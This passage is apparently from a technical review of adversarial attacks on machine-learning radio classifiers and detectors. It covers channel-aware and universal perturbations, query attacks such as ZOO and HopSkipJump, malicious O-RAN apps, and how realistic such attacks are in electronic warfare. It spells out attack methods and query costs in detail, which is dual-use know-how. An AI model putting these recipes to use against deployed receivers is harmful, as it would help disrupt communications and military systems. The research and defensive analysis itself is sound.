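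Suppose a signal has two samples with channel gains of 1 and 0.1, and the gradient is equally large at both. Inversion sends amplitudes in the ratio 1 to 10, so nearly all the power goes into the sample with the lower gain. The conjugate method sends them in the ratio 10 to 1 and, with the same transmitted power, raises the loss five times as much, an advantage of 14 dB.

Kim and colleagues simulated an attacker transmitting to two receivers over different channels, and a perturbation designed for one receiver's channel had no effect on the other receiver. They could fool both with a single transmission only by optimising the perturbation over both known channels together. An attacker that guesses its channel wrongly has the same problem, because its perturbation is fitted to a channel that the signal doesn't pass through.

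In the same study, knowing the channel helped a transmitting attacker more than knowing the input signal. An attacker that knew the exact channel but had only 40 previously collected signals did better than one that knew the exact signal but only how the channel usually behaves.

Noise matters less than a wrong phase, because noise only adds random error to a perturbation, while a wrong phase changes its direction. Zhang and colleagues sent FGSM perturbations through channels with noise but no fading. On the modulation data, with noise on the attacker's path 10 dB below the signal, a perturbation as strong as that noise cut accuracy to about 40%, compared with about 80% on clean signals.

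### Arriving on time

Timing is a more basic obstacle to attacks that tailor the perturbation to the signal. The attacker needs a whole window of the signal to compute the gradient for it. By the time the attacker has received all 128 samples, the target has received them too, or is about to, and the attacker still has to compute the perturbation. Unless the signal is predictable, the perturbation can only affect a later window.

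An attacker can sometimes prepare for a signal before it is sent. A transmitter that hides its own modulation has access to the signal in advance, and the opening of a packet is often the same every time. But if an attacker perturbs someone else's unpredictable data in the air, the perturbation will arrive late.

Zhang and colleagues tested how delay affects an attack, using FGSM as their example. They shifted the perturbation relative to the signal both by a number of samples within the window and by whole windows, so that a perturbation made for one window was applied to another.

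The protocol classifier judges 512 samples at a time, and shifting the perturbation by a single sample weakened the attack a lot. The attack kept weakening until the shift reached about 100 samples, but it still did more damage than noise of equal power. Shifting the perturbation by whole windows also weakened the attack gradually, and the effect levelled off after about 50 windows. This decline is probably gradual because the windows overlap heavily, so a perturbation made for the previous window is misplaced by just one sample.

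The modulation result is worse for the attacker. On RML2016.10a at the highest SNR, the attack lost most of its strength within a shift of a few samples and stopped weakening at about ten. A weak perturbation ($\epsilon = 0.001$, a PSR of about -16 dB) shifted by more than ten samples was about as damaging as noise of equal power. Stronger perturbations lost less of their strength. Shifting by one whole window also weakened the attack, but shifting further did not weaken it more, since the dataset is shuffled and all other windows are equally unrelated.

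Ten samples is about the length of one symbol in this dataset, so if the perturbation slips by that much, each part of it lands on a symbol it was not designed for. At a million samples a second, ten samples is 10 microseconds, which corresponds to 3 kilometres of extra path. A nearby attacker would lose alignment because of the time spent waiting for the window and then computing, not because of distance.

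Zhang and colleagues also removed part of the perturbation to simulate an attacker that listens first and transmits for the rest of the window. On the protocol data, the attack was hardly less effective with fewer than 50 of the 512 samples missing, and it was still more effective than equal-power noise with 300 missing. On the modulation data, its effectiveness fell nearly in proportion to the number of missing samples beyond ten. However, the remaining samples were perfectly aligned and came from a gradient computed on the complete window, which an attacker that stopped listening partway through would not have.

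### One perturbation for every signal

A universal perturbation avoids the problem of lateness because the attacker can compute it in advance. Sadeghi and Larsson gave a simple recipe in 2018. They take $N$ example windows and compute the gradient of the loss for each, scaled to length 1, which gives directions $n_1, \dots, n_N$. They then look for the single direction $v$ of length 1 that these have most in common:

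$$\max_{\|v\|_2 = 1} \sum_{i=1}^{N} (n_i \cdot v)^2$$

The perturbation is the first principal component $v$ of the stacked gradients, scaled to the allowed power. Standard software can compute $v$ directly. With 50 windows, the calculation took 0.3 seconds. An earlier method from image research, which builds a separate perturbation for each example, took 20 to 30 seconds and fooled the classifier less often. At a PSR of -10 dB, the perturbation cut VT-CNN2's accuracy by half, far more than Gaussian noise of the same power did.

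The black-box attack computed the perturbation on a fully connected network with hidden layers of 1,024, 1,024, 1,024, 512 and 128 units, which has little in common with the convolutional VT-CNN2. It also shifted the perturbation in time by a random amount. This attack was about as damaging as the white-box version without a shift.

The shifts were circular, so samples pushed off the end of the window reappeared at the start. This describes a realistic transmission, because if the attacker repeats the same 128 samples without a break, every 128-sample window the receiver cuts contains one complete, circularly shifted copy. The attacker does need the right window length.

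Zhang and colleagues write that universal perturbations tolerate shifts by whole windows but not by a fraction of a window. Sadeghi and Larsson's test contradicts this, because its circular shifts moved the perturbation within the window. This doesn't affect Zhang and colleagues' own measurements, which all use perturbations tailored to a signal.

Under the linear account, one fixed waveform should not work. Scrambled BPSK data makes a window $x$ and its mirror image $-x$ equally likely. If the network treats the two alike, as a good classifier should, their gradients point in opposite directions, so a fixed perturbation helps the classifier on one exactly as much as it hurts on the other. The formula for $v$ misses this cancellation because its squares count a gradient pointing along $v$ the same as one pointing against it.

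A universal perturbation must therefore work through effects that the linear account ignores. One plausible mechanism is that the network detects the added waveform itself and treats it as evidence of a different modulation, regardless of the underlying signal.

That would also explain why the attack still works when its timing or phase is wrong, since a waveform that works on both $x$ and $-x$ works at two opposite phases relative to the signal. However, the universal attack needs more power than a window-specific one for the same effect. At an SNR of 10 dB and a PSR of about -10 dB, Sadeghi and Larsson's window-specific attack caused complete misclassification, while the universal one only halved the accuracy.

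Kim and colleagues added the fading channel that Sadeghi and Larsson had left out. For an attacker that knows only the statistical distribution of its channel, they drew random channels from that distribution, computed a channel-aware perturbation for a different example signal on each channel, and took the first principal component of the results. They also tried a variational autoencoder in place of the principal component. The autoencoder did better when the attacker knew the exact channel but made little difference otherwise.

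In the black-box case the attacker also lacks the target's weights. When the surrogate had the same architecture as the target but was trained on different data, the attack did about as well as one by an attacker who knew the weights but not the exact channel. When the surrogate had one extra hidden layer of 256 units, the attack at high power did only about as well as the white-box attack that ignores the channel.

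This result seems to conflict with Sadeghi and Larsson's, in which perturbations from a surrogate that differed far more from VT-CNN2 lost almost none of their effect. Fading may explain the difference, since a perturbation that must work across many channels has less strength left to overcome a mismatch between networks. Kim and colleagues also tried only one different architecture, which may have been a poor surrogate. Either way, near-perfect transfer without fading is weak evidence that an attack will transfer with fading.

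Bahramali, Nasr and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Adversarial Attacks Against DNN-Based Wireless Communication Systems*, train a generator, a network that turns a random number into a perturbation. To handle the unknown phase, they rotate each perturbation by a random angle during training, so the generator learns waveforms that work at any phase. The attacker can draw a new waveform for every transmission without knowing anything about the signal.

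For the black-box test on modulation recognition, they trained the generator against a fully connected surrogate much like Sadeghi and Larsson's, then attacked a VT-CNN2-type convolutional network on windows at an SNR of 10 dB. The attack was slightly weaker than the white-box version but still effective. They found the same for a learned transmitter and receiver pair and for a network that decodes OFDM signals, which spread data over many narrow frequencies. A random rotation is a much milder channel than Kim and colleagues', since it does not vary in strength.

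On an undefended modulation classifier, the generator did no better than a single universal perturbation, but it did better against a receiver that tried to remove the perturbation. Such a receiver can have its partner send known pilot signals, then subtract them from what arrives to estimate a perturbation that never changes. When the receiver subtracted this estimate, the single perturbation lowered accuracy only from 69% to 67%. Against the generator, the same kind of defence left accuracy at 23%. *A Neural Rejection System Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Radio Signal Classification* presents a different defence, which also kept accuracy significantly above that of an undefended network in tests with white-box universal perturbations.

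### Recorded and transmitted signals

All of these results come from simulated signals. In 2025, Ma and colleagues used real signals for the task of identifying individual transmitters. They used a software-defined receiver in an office to record 20 devices that use LoRa, a long-range, low-power radio standard. Ten devices belonged to the attacker and ten to the target system.

Ma and colleagues ran the most realistic timing test described here. A LoRa packet opens with eight identical preamble symbols of about a millisecond each. The attacker uses the first two to detect the packet and synchronise, then starts transmitting after a further delay of up to one millisecond for travel and processing, so its perturbation covers between 63% and 75% of the preamble. They compared this attacker with an ideal one that covers the whole preamble and with one that transmits continuously without synchronising.

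The ideal attacker did best, followed by the synchronised one and then the unsynchronised one, so timing mattered here even though the perturbation was universal. This probably differs from Sadeghi and Larsson's result because a preamble is the same in every packet. A universal perturbation can be fitted to the preamble's exact shape, which makes it less effective when it arrives at the wrong moment. Random data has no such fixed shape. The synchronised attacker could nearly match the ideal one by using more power.

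Perturbations computed from August 2022 recordings fooled a convolutional network on about 84% of packets at a PSR of -16 dB, and the rate barely changed on packets recorded about four months later. In the hardest test, the 81.7% success rate came at a PSR of -18 dB, where equal-power noise caused errors on only about 0.4% of packets, an unusually clear margin. That success rate is also close to the maximum of 90%. A strong universal perturbation makes the network give every packet the same label, which is correct a tenth of the time with ten devices.

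But Ma and colleagues never transmitted the perturbation. They added it to the processed spectrogram that the network receives. Two signals in the air don't combine that way. A spectrogram records power, and the power of two overlapping signals with amplitudes $a$ and $b$ is

$$|a|^2 + |b|^2 + 2|a||b|\cos\varphi$$

where $\varphi$ is the phase between them. For an interfering signal 18 dB weaker than the original, the last term can be 16 times as large as $|b|^2$. Most of the change at the network's input would depend on a phase the attacker doesn't control. The recordings also came from devices two metres from the receiver with a clear line of sight, which Ma and colleagues themselves regard as ideal conditions. The experiment is good evidence that perturbations survive a change of hardware and the passing of months, and it leaves the attacker's own channel untested.

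Kim, Panchagatti and colleagues did transmit their perturbations in a 2026 Wi-Fi experiment, but the router was altering its own packets. The perturbations were therefore aligned with the signal and shared its channel, unlike those from a separate attacker.

Simulations have slowly begun to include the attacker's channel more often. *Intelligent Disruption* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares 17 earlier studies of attacks on wireless systems and marks only four as modelling the attacker's channel. The paper's own attack targets learned receivers. It feeds the channel to a generator that adapts the perturbation as the target moves, and it assumes that the attackers, the transmitter and the receivers are synchronised.

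## Querying the target

A perturbation loses part of its effect when it moves from the attacker's surrogate to the target. A query attack avoids that loss by working on the target itself. The attacker submits an input, observes the response, adjusts the input and tries again. The attacker usually has to repeat this process for each new signal, whereas an attacker who uses the target to label training data for a surrogate only has to collect those labels once.

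*Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) gives the current definitions of two types of attack, both of which limit the attacker to a budget of queries. In a score-based attack, each query returns the target's score or probability for every label. In a decision-based or label-only attack, it returns only the predicted label. Score-based attacks are generally stronger because the attacker can see progress before the label changes. For example, if a perturbation lowers the probability of QPSK from 0.90 to 0.85, a score-based attacker can tell that the perturbation is helping, while a label-only attacker sees "QPSK" both times.

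### Estimating a gradient from scores

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, showed how to run a gradient attack without the target's weights. ZOO stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which uses a function's values but not its derivatives. The attacker first turns the scores into a single number:

$$f(x) = \max\Big\{\log F_{y}(x) - \max_{i \neq y} \log F_i(x),\; -\kappa\Big\}$$

Here $F_i(x)$ is the probability that the target gives to label $i$, and $y$ is the original label. The number is positive while the original label leads and negative once another overtakes it, and $\kappa$ is the required lead, as in the Carlini-Wagner attack. The formula uses a logarithm because a well-trained network often gives one label nearly all the probability, which would hide small changes among the others.

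To find how $f$ depends on one input number, the attacker raises that number by a small amount $h$, asks for the scores, lowers it by $h$ and asks again:

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

where $e_i$ is 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. A window from RML2016.10a has 256 numbers, so a full gradient takes 512 queries. A 1,024-sample window from RML2018.01A takes 4,096. By the standards of image research both are small. A 64-by-64 colour picture needs 24,576 queries, and the images that the Inception-v3 network takes need 536,406.

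An attack may need hundreds of gradient steps, so ZOO avoids computing full gradients. It picks some of the input numbers at random, estimates the slope for those alone, and immediately updates them. For large images, it also searches over a coarse pattern with fewer numbers and enlarges it to full size. A radio attacker could similarly save queries by changing only the frequencies within the signal's bandwidth. The band-limited SFFAA attack adjusts 31 of 128 frequency components, each with a real and an imaginary part, so estimating their gradient by finite differences would take 124 queries instead of 512.

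On images, ZOO did about as well as the white-box Carlini-Wagner attack and much better than attacks through a surrogate model. In their paper on modulation recognition, Lin and colleagues called ZOO one of the most interesting black-box methods, but they used a surrogate for their own attacks.

### Working from labels alone

Finite differences fail when the attacker sees only labels. Almost everywhere, a small change leaves the label as it was, so the estimated slope is zero. The exception is the decision boundary, where a tiny step can change the label. HopSkipJump, by Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019), in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, works along that boundary. For an untargeted attack on a window $x$, it goes as follows:

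1. Blend $x$ with more and more random noise until the target mislabels it. The result is a successful attack, but a very loud one.
2. Search for the boundary between $x$ and the mislabelled window. The attacker tests the midpoint, keeps the half that contains the change of label, and repeats. At the precision that the method prescribes, a window of 256 numbers takes 12 queries.
3. At the boundary point $x_t$, add $B$ small random probes, one at a time, and record whether the target still gives a wrong label. Average the probes, counting those that keep the label wrong as positive and the others as negative.
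4. Step in the direction of that average, away from the correct label. If the label turns out to be right again, halve the step until it is wrong.
5. Return to step 2. The new boundary point is usually closer to $x$, so the perturbation is weaker.

The estimate in step 3 is

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{B-1}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\big(\phi(x_t + \delta u_b) - \bar{\phi}\big)\,u_b$$

where $u_b$ is a random direction, $\delta$ is the size of the probe, $\phi$ is 1 for a wrong label and $-1$ for the right one, and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average of the answers. Near the boundary, about half of the probes land on each side. Their movements along the boundary are random and tend to cancel, while their movements across it add up, so the average points across the boundary.

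The first round uses 100 probes and round $t$ uses $100\sqrt{t}$, because later steps need a more accurate direction. Ten rounds on a 256-number window therefore take roughly 2,400 queries. The table gives the median length of the untargeted perturbations on three sets of images, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

| Images | Input numbers | 1,000 queries | 5,000 queries | 20,000 queries | Power saved from 1,000 to 20,000 |
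|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 784 | 2.46 | 1.67 | 1.48 | 4 dB |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 3,072 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.13 | 13 dB |
| Large photographs (ImageNet) | 150,528 | 9.75 | 2.30 | 0.84 | 21 dB |

On the smallest inputs, most of the attack's gains came from the first thousand queries. A radio window is even smaller, which suggests that someone attacking a modulation classifier would gain little from more than a few thousand queries if they could get clean answers.

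Targeted attacks need more queries than untargeted ones. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that a label-only targeted attack on images usually takes 10,000 to 50,000 queries. Starting one such attack from a perturbation crafted on a surrogate cut its average from 10,522 queries to 2,350, and half of the images needed 12 or fewer. *Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) presents an attack designed for budgets under 1,000 queries. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) finds that a poor starting direction is hard to correct with fewer than 100 queries.

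A label-only attack can also do worse than random noise. *Benchmarking Quantum Machine Learning for Power-System Attack Detection* (2026) ran one on a quantum classifier with about 600 queries per data point. Random noise within half a standard deviation changed the label of 28 of 67 points, but for 22 to 27 of those 28, the attack returned a perturbation larger than that limit. Even with about 10,900 queries, it missed the closer errors on 18 to 22 of them. Relying on the attack alone would have overestimated the classifier's robustness.

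### The cost over the air

On a computer, the same input always gets the same answer. Over the air, each query reaches the target with fresh noise.

Suppose that the attacker has found the boundary and tries each of the 256 numbers a little higher and a little lower, which takes 512 queries, and that each label it sees is right 80% of the time. It can repeat every query nine times and take the majority. The majority is right if at least five of the nine answers are:

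$$\sum_{k=5}^{9}\binom{9}{k}\,0.8^k\,0.2^{\,9-k} \approx 0.98$$

The repeats bring the cost to 4,608 transmissions for one gradient, and about ten of the 512 majorities will still be wrong.

A few wrong answers do little harm to a gradient estimate but can ruin a boundary search, where each answer determines which half of the interval to keep. If each answer is right 80% of the time, a 12-query search has about a 7% chance of getting every answer right. Sending each query nine times and taking the majority answer raises that to 79%, but takes 108 queries.

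In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) tested how wrong answers affect HopSkipJump on handwritten digits. When they changed 5% of the answers at random, the perturbations became nearly four times as long, which is about 11 dB more power. Repeating each query three times and taking the majority answer almost removed this increase at 5%, but at 10% the perturbations were still twice as long as with no changed answers. Their own attack estimates how noisy the answers are near the boundary and adjusts the number of queries to match. It kept the perturbations at their original length with less than half the queries of the majority vote.

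Their analysis also shows that repeating a query is a poor use of it. If the attacker sends $n$ different random probes from a sharp boundary in $d$ dimensions, and a share $\epsilon$ of the answers is wrong, reaching a cosine of $C$ with the true gradient takes about

$$n \approx \frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{C^2}{1-C^2}\cdot\frac{d-1}{(1-2\epsilon)^2}$$

For 256 numbers, estimating the gradient direction to a cosine of 0.5 takes 134 probes if every answer is correct and 371 if a fifth are wrong. At that cosine, the attacker needs 6 dB more power than with the true gradient. Repeating each probe nine times would raise the total to about 1,300. A new probe adds information about the direction even if its answer is unreliable, so the method that uses 4,608 transmissions is careful but wasteful.

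The formula assumes that errors are equally likely on all probes, but receiver noise causes more errors on smaller ones. HopSkipJump sets the length of its probes to $1/d$ of the perturbation's length. If the perturbation is as strong as the noise, a probe on a 256-number window is 48 dB weaker than the noise, and the answer to it is right about 50.1% of the time. If the boundary is roughly flat at this scale, a probe needs about the same power as the noise for 75% right answers and almost 3 dB more for 80%. The example above therefore assumes that the attacker sends thousands of probes stronger than the noise to find one perturbation that might be weaker than it.

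The attacker also has to use the same window for every query, which rules out perturbing someone else's unpredictable data, because each of those windows can be queried only once. The channel has to stay constant as well. Sending 4,608 windows back to back takes about 0.6 seconds, long enough for the channel to change if either radio is moving.

### A query attack on a signal detector

There are query attacks on neural networks that classify radio signals, but their query counts are hard to find. Ma and colleagues mention a 2024 attack that misleads a transmitter-identification network by changing a single line of a spectrogram. They doubt that it is practical because the victim has no reason to cooperate. Another 2024 attack, on signal recognition networks, uses one-bit compressed sensing, which recovers a list of numbers with only a few large entries, such as some gradients, from yes-or-no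 answers. The blending attack by Guo and colleagues also needs queries at the start to choose its partner signals.

The best documented case is a label-only attack on a detection network, which finds the signals in a recording before anything classifies them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) adapted HopSkipJump to this task in *A Black-Box Query Adversarial Attack Method for Signal Detection Networks*. HopSkipJump requires a yes-or-no answer, but a detector doesn't output a single label. They therefore count the signals it reports and treat an attack as successful when a set share of them disappears, 0.3 in the main experiment.

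Their other change reduces the number of queries by probing and perturbing only a chosen share of the samples, those with the largest amplitude. They chose these samples because ordinary gradient attacks on the detector tended to make the largest changes to the strongest parts of the signal. The 2% of samples changed most and the 2% with the largest amplitude overlapped by about 35%, compared with the 2% expected by chance.

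The result is given as mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses signals or reports false ones. Both versions of the attack used the same number of queries, and each row of noise has the same strength as the attack in the row above it.

| Input | mAP | Recall | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean signals | 0.872 | 0.813 | – |
| Attack on all samples | 0.519 | 0.508 | 48.0% |
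| Random noise of equal strength | 0.549 | 0.539 | 40.8% |
| Attack on the strongest samples | 0.492 | 0.478 | 49.2% |
| Random noise of equal strength | 0.555 | 0.550 | 36.6% |

The reported 43.6% fall in mAP is relative, from 0.872 to 0.492, and noise alone produced more than four fifths of it. The sparse search was only slightly better than the full search. Its success rate was 1.2 percentage points higher, and it used 5.00% of the signal's energy instead of 5.18%, a difference of less than 0.2 dB.

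The sparse search looks better when compared with noise, though. Its success rate was 12.6 points above that of noise, compared with 7.2 points for the full search. Concentrating the queries on fewer numbers evidently gave a better direction, even if most of the damage came from interference alone at a PSR of about -13 dB.

### Where a target gives answers

An online classifier is the easiest target to query because it takes uploaded samples and returns a label or scores, with no wireless channel in between. Usama and colleagues assumed such a service for modulation classification. The operator can limit the query rate, but a rate limit by itself is a weak defence. In 2019, Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests a minute, so 2,400 queries would take about 80 seconds.

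Recognising the pattern of queries works better, because an attack sends many nearly identical inputs. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) detected attacks after an average of 45 queries on ImageNet and 20 on CIFAR-10. HopSkipJump would not have finished its first round by then. An attack that starts from a good surrogate might already have finished, since half of the images in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* needed 12 queries or fewer. A radio service would have a harder time telling attacks from normal traffic this way, because ordinary transmitters also repeat the same preamble.

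An attacker querying a target over the air has to infer the classifier's decision from what the target does. Kim and colleagues inferred a two-way decision from whether the target transmitted, and Erpek and colleagues used acknowledgements. A system that identifies devices by their hardware flaws may also reveal its decision if it admits recognised devices to a network and turns others away. These behaviours give the attacker at most one bit each time the target acts.

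### Applications that share a database

An attacker can run a program alongside the classifier in a cellular network that uses the open radio access network (O-RAN) standards. These standards let an operator combine base-station equipment from several vendors and install third-party programs to manage it. Programs called xApps run on a controller that reacts within 10 milliseconds to 1 second, while rApps make slower decisions. Both read network measurements from a shared database. A malicious program with access to that database can see another program's exact inputs and may be able to change them.

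Sapavath, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental Study of Adversarial Attacks on ML-based xApps in O-RAN*, misled an interference classifier this way on a laboratory network. Chiejina, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *System-level Analysis of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses on Intelligence in O-RAN*, did the same on an over-the-air LTE/5G testbed. The classifier in the 2024 study detects whether a jammer is interfering with a phone's signal, using either a spectrogram of the last 10 milliseconds or 15 successive readings of four performance measurements. When it detects a jammer, the network switches to a modulation and coding scheme that adapts to the interference. The malicious xApp alters the stored data so that the classifier misses the jammer. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, accuracy fell from 98% to 0% on spectrograms and from 97.9% to 3.7% on measurements.

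Chiejina and colleagues' attack is white-box. They assume that the malicious program has complete information about the classifier, and the program neither queries nor copies it.

Gajjar, Khoja and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box Evasion Attacks on Data-Driven Open RAN Apps*, dropped that assumption for the same classifier. Their program observes the inputs and resulting labels during ordinary operation, without choosing any inputs itself. It trains several surrogates on this data and uses them to compute perturbations. HopSkipJump would be poorly suited here because ten rounds would take about 2,500 decisions, or 25 seconds at the controller's fastest rate, to perturb one spectrogram that covers 10 milliseconds.

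The table shows the share of clean spectrograms on which each surrogate agreed with the target, and the target's accuracy under two attacks of roughly similar strength. With two labels, guessing gives about 50%.

| Surrogate | Agreement with target | Accuracy under FGSM, $\epsilon = 0.2$ | Accuracy under universal perturbation, $\epsilon = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same design as the target | 98.9% | 5.8% | 35.8% |
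| DenseNet | 99.6% | 66.2% | 37.3% |
| ResNet | 98.8% | 50.3% | 76.4% |
| MobileNet | 82.8% | 63.6% | 59.8% |
| Single layer | 62.3% | 81.0% | 72.0% |

Agreement with the target is a poor predictor of which surrogate will work. ResNet matched the target almost perfectly, yet its universal perturbation was the least effective of the five. On an easy task with two labels, most clean spectrograms probably lie far from the decision boundary, so a surrogate can agree with the target on them without having a similar boundary. The direction of the perturbation also matters, since FGSM perturbations of nearly equal size left accuracy anywhere from 5.8% to 81.0%.

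FGSM was too slow to be usable. Computing a perturbation took 1.4 seconds on MobileNet and 4 seconds on DenseNet, so 64.5% and 87.5% of spectrograms, respectively, would have passed through unaltered. A universal perturbation was computed in advance, so it reached every spectrogram. In the live test, it made the network keep a fixed modulation and coding scheme under jamming, and throughput fell.

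Gajjar and colleagues also attacked an rApp that switches cells off to save power, this time trying to force a specific wrong decision. The best black-box perturbation succeeded on 69% of inputs, compared with 79% when the attacker's network had the same design as the target. In an emulator, switching off two of six extra cells at a busy hour caused a sudden drop in throughput.

Sources disagree on how easily a program could get such access. *Exploiting and Securing ML Solutions in Near-RT RIC* (2024) cites the O-RAN Alliance's security group on databases that lack authentication or authorisation. Gajjar and colleagues describe requirements for both, and limits on what each program may read and write, but argue that misconfigured permissions and compromised suppliers would still let an attacker in.

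An attacker with write access to stored spectrograms has less need for a perturbation, because they could replace a spectrogram with an old one from a quiet moment, without a surrogate or gradient. A small perturbation helps only if someone checks the stored data, and even at $\epsilon = 0.03$, the altered spectrogram that Chiejina and colleagues show is visibly different from the original.

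## How realistic the assumptions are in electronic warfare

Electronic warfare is the military contest over the radio spectrum. Each side tries to find and identify the other's transmitters, to jam or deceive its receivers, and to protect its own. The claim that black-box attacks matter in this contest rests on six premises:

1. The enemy uses a learned classifier, and its output drives a decision.
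2. The attacker can collect signals like those the classifier learned from.
3. The attacker gets labels or some other feedback.
4. The perturbation still has usable power, timing and form after the air and the receiver's filters have altered it.
5. The classifier stays the same for long enough.
6. The attack does more than ordinary jamming or deception would at the same power.

If each of the six premises had an independent 80% chance of holding, all six would hold about 26% of the time. That probably understates the attacker's chances, because an attacker can compensate for some failed premises. With good recordings, it can craft a perturbation on a surrogate without feedback, and with a universal perturbation, it needs less exact timing.

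The attacks on radio receivers described so far took place in simulations, on recorded signals or on laboratory equipment. None was used in a military operation or targeted a fielded military receiver. An armed force that had fooled an enemy classifier would have good reason to keep it secret, so the lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that nobody has tried.

### What the label decides

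Learned signal classifiers have at least reached military test aircraft. The American arms company Raytheon has flown machine learning software in a radar warning receiver, the instrument that tells an aircrew which radars are pointing at them. FlightGlobal reported that the tests took place in December 2024 on a company F-16 near Tucson, Arizona. According to RTX (2025), Raytheon's parent company, the system adds AI models to Raytheon's existing receivers to identify and rank threats. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that Raytheon expected the US Air Force to buy it that year for some of its older fighters. That expectation does not establish that the system was fielded, and test flights alone do not show how the network responds to signals designed to fool it.

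Other vendors advertise similar products. Military Embedded Systems' *Radio-frequency counter-drone engine detects uncataloged emissions* covers RfAI-3, which DroneShield designed to identify drones by their radio emissions, including uncatalogued ones. RF Globalnet's *DeepSig Unveils A New Way To See Signals* covers a new version of OmniSIG, DeepSig's software for detecting and analysing signals. Seck (2026), in *AI tool has ‘saved a lot of aircraft’ in Epic Fury*, reported that the head of US Air Force Special Operations Command credited an AI tool with saving aircraft and described how necessity had pushed the service to use machine learning in combat. This is good evidence that learned software is used in combat, but much weaker evidence about signal classifiers, since the tool may do something else.

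It is therefore reasonable to assume that some enemy receivers contain a learned classifier, but fooling it may not change what the enemy does. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with Facebook's spam filter, which has several layers that each mix machine learning with other techniques. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries, and a spammer has to get past every layer. A radar warning receiver may be similar. If its older identification method still runs alongside the learned classifier, a perturbation has to fool both.

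The attacker also needs the classifier to assign a useful wrong label. To hide a drone from a system that flags unfamiliar emissions, the attacker would have to make the drone's signal look like something harmless, because a signal that merely looked strange would still raise an alarm. Targeted attacks of this kind transfer much worse than untargeted ones.

Receivers can also combine many windows before deciding, so an attack that causes many errors on single windows may still fail. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the VT-CNN2 classifier labeled 44% to 63% of RML2016.10a windows correctly under transferred DeepFool perturbations. Suppose a classifier labels 45% of windows correctly and gives no single wrong label to more than 20% of them. Over 100 windows, which last about 13 milliseconds at a million samples a second, the right label leads its nearest rival by 25 votes on average, with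 a standard deviation of about 8. A receiver that takes the most common label would almost always be correct.

That calculation assumes that the errors are independent and spread over several labels. Some universal perturbations push nearly everything to one label, and more windows would then only increase the receiver's confidence in the wrong label. Published per-window success rates do not distinguish these cases, although the difference could determine whether the attack works in war.

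### Getting signals and feedback

An attacker can easily get training signals for civil radio. *Magmaw* (Chang, Sun and colleagues, 2023), an attack on learned radio links, assumes that the attacker knows the kind of network and the transmission technique because communication standards are public. The attacker trains its surrogates on public data that differs from the target's own. Many military waveforms have no public specification, so an attacker would have to infer more about them from recordings.

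Xing and colleagues, who work at China's National University of Defense Technology, simulated their radar-jamming dataset because real engagement data is classified. It contains 1,000 signals for each of ten jamming types, all based on one kind of radar pulse. They trained the surrogate and target models on data from the same simulator, so the reported transfer rates don't measure the effect of differences between simulated and real signals. They call their attacker strictly black-box, but it knows the structure and features of the target's input.

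The assumption that an attacker has data similar to the classifier's training data is easier to satisfy when the attacker's own signals are being classified. An enemy that wants to recognise a force's radios has to train its classifier on that force's signals, and the force has perfect copies of them. But the force lacks the enemy's recordings, with their particular noise and distortion, and doesn't know which other signals the classifier has labels for.

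The sceptics' strongest objection concerns feedback from the target classifier. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that network intrusion detection systems, which monitor computer traffic for signs of an attack, are not designed for outsiders to query, and that a real attacker has no access to their gradients. A military receiver that only listens is even harder to query, because it transmits nothing that could reveal how it classified a signal.

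Optimists reply that an attacker can do without the target's output. Chang and colleagues' attacker never sees it and relies on transfer alone. This is a legitimate way around the problem, but it has a drawback that is not apparent in laboratory results. The experimenters can measure whether the attack worked, but the attacker they describe cannot, and so has no way to choose between two surrogates that produce different perturbations.

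Expert knowledge can replace some of the missing feedback. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team used 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Apruzzese and colleagues found that both teams relied only on their knowledge of the subject. The winning team submitted last and the third-placed team first, so using fewer queries may have taken longer. A radio engineer has comparable knowledge, such as which modulations resemble each other.

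With captured equipment, an attacker could answer several of these questions at once. None of the radio attacks described so far began with a captured military receiver, so any estimate of how much an attacker would learn from one, and how quickly, rests on reasoning rather than published measurements.

### Magmaw and the path through the air

Magmaw is one of the better tests of whether a perturbation survives real transmission. It attacks pairs of neural networks rather than signal classifiers. One network turns images, video, speech or text directly into radio symbols, and the other reconstructs the content at the receiver. The attacker's problem is much the same as with a classifier, because it has to use a weak signal from its own antenna to disrupt a network it can't inspect.

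Chang and colleagues train a perturbation generator in four steps:

1. They build surrogate systems for all four kinds of content, with several modulations and coding rates, and train the generator to damage all of them.
2. They repeat each perturbation until it covers the longest signal the target might send, and shuffle it across the narrow frequencies that carry the data.
3. They shift it randomly in time and phase, so that the generator learns waveforms that don't depend on exact alignment.
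4. They train a second network to tell perturbed signals from clean ones, and reward the generator for fooling it.

The attacker knows the carrier frequency and how its own channel to the receiver usually behaves, but it doesn't know the content, the modulation, the coding rate or the channel between the two victims.

The test used software-defined radios in a room of about 10 by 8 metres, with and without a clear line of sight. The perturbation had 1% to 10% of the signal's power (a PSR of -20 to -10 dB). It reduced image quality by up to 8.04 dB, or about 6.4 times as much squared error. Random noise of the same strength did far less damage. A universal perturbation made without allowing for timing or differences in content also did far less, by up to 5.68 dB on images.

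In another test, the receiver passed the reconstructed video to classifiers that recognise human activities, or video with sound to one that recognises events. Magmaw fooled these classifiers 81.6% of the time on average, only 8.7% less than an attack with full knowledge of them. The transfer is impressive because Chang and colleagues used surrogates with different architectures from the target classifiers.

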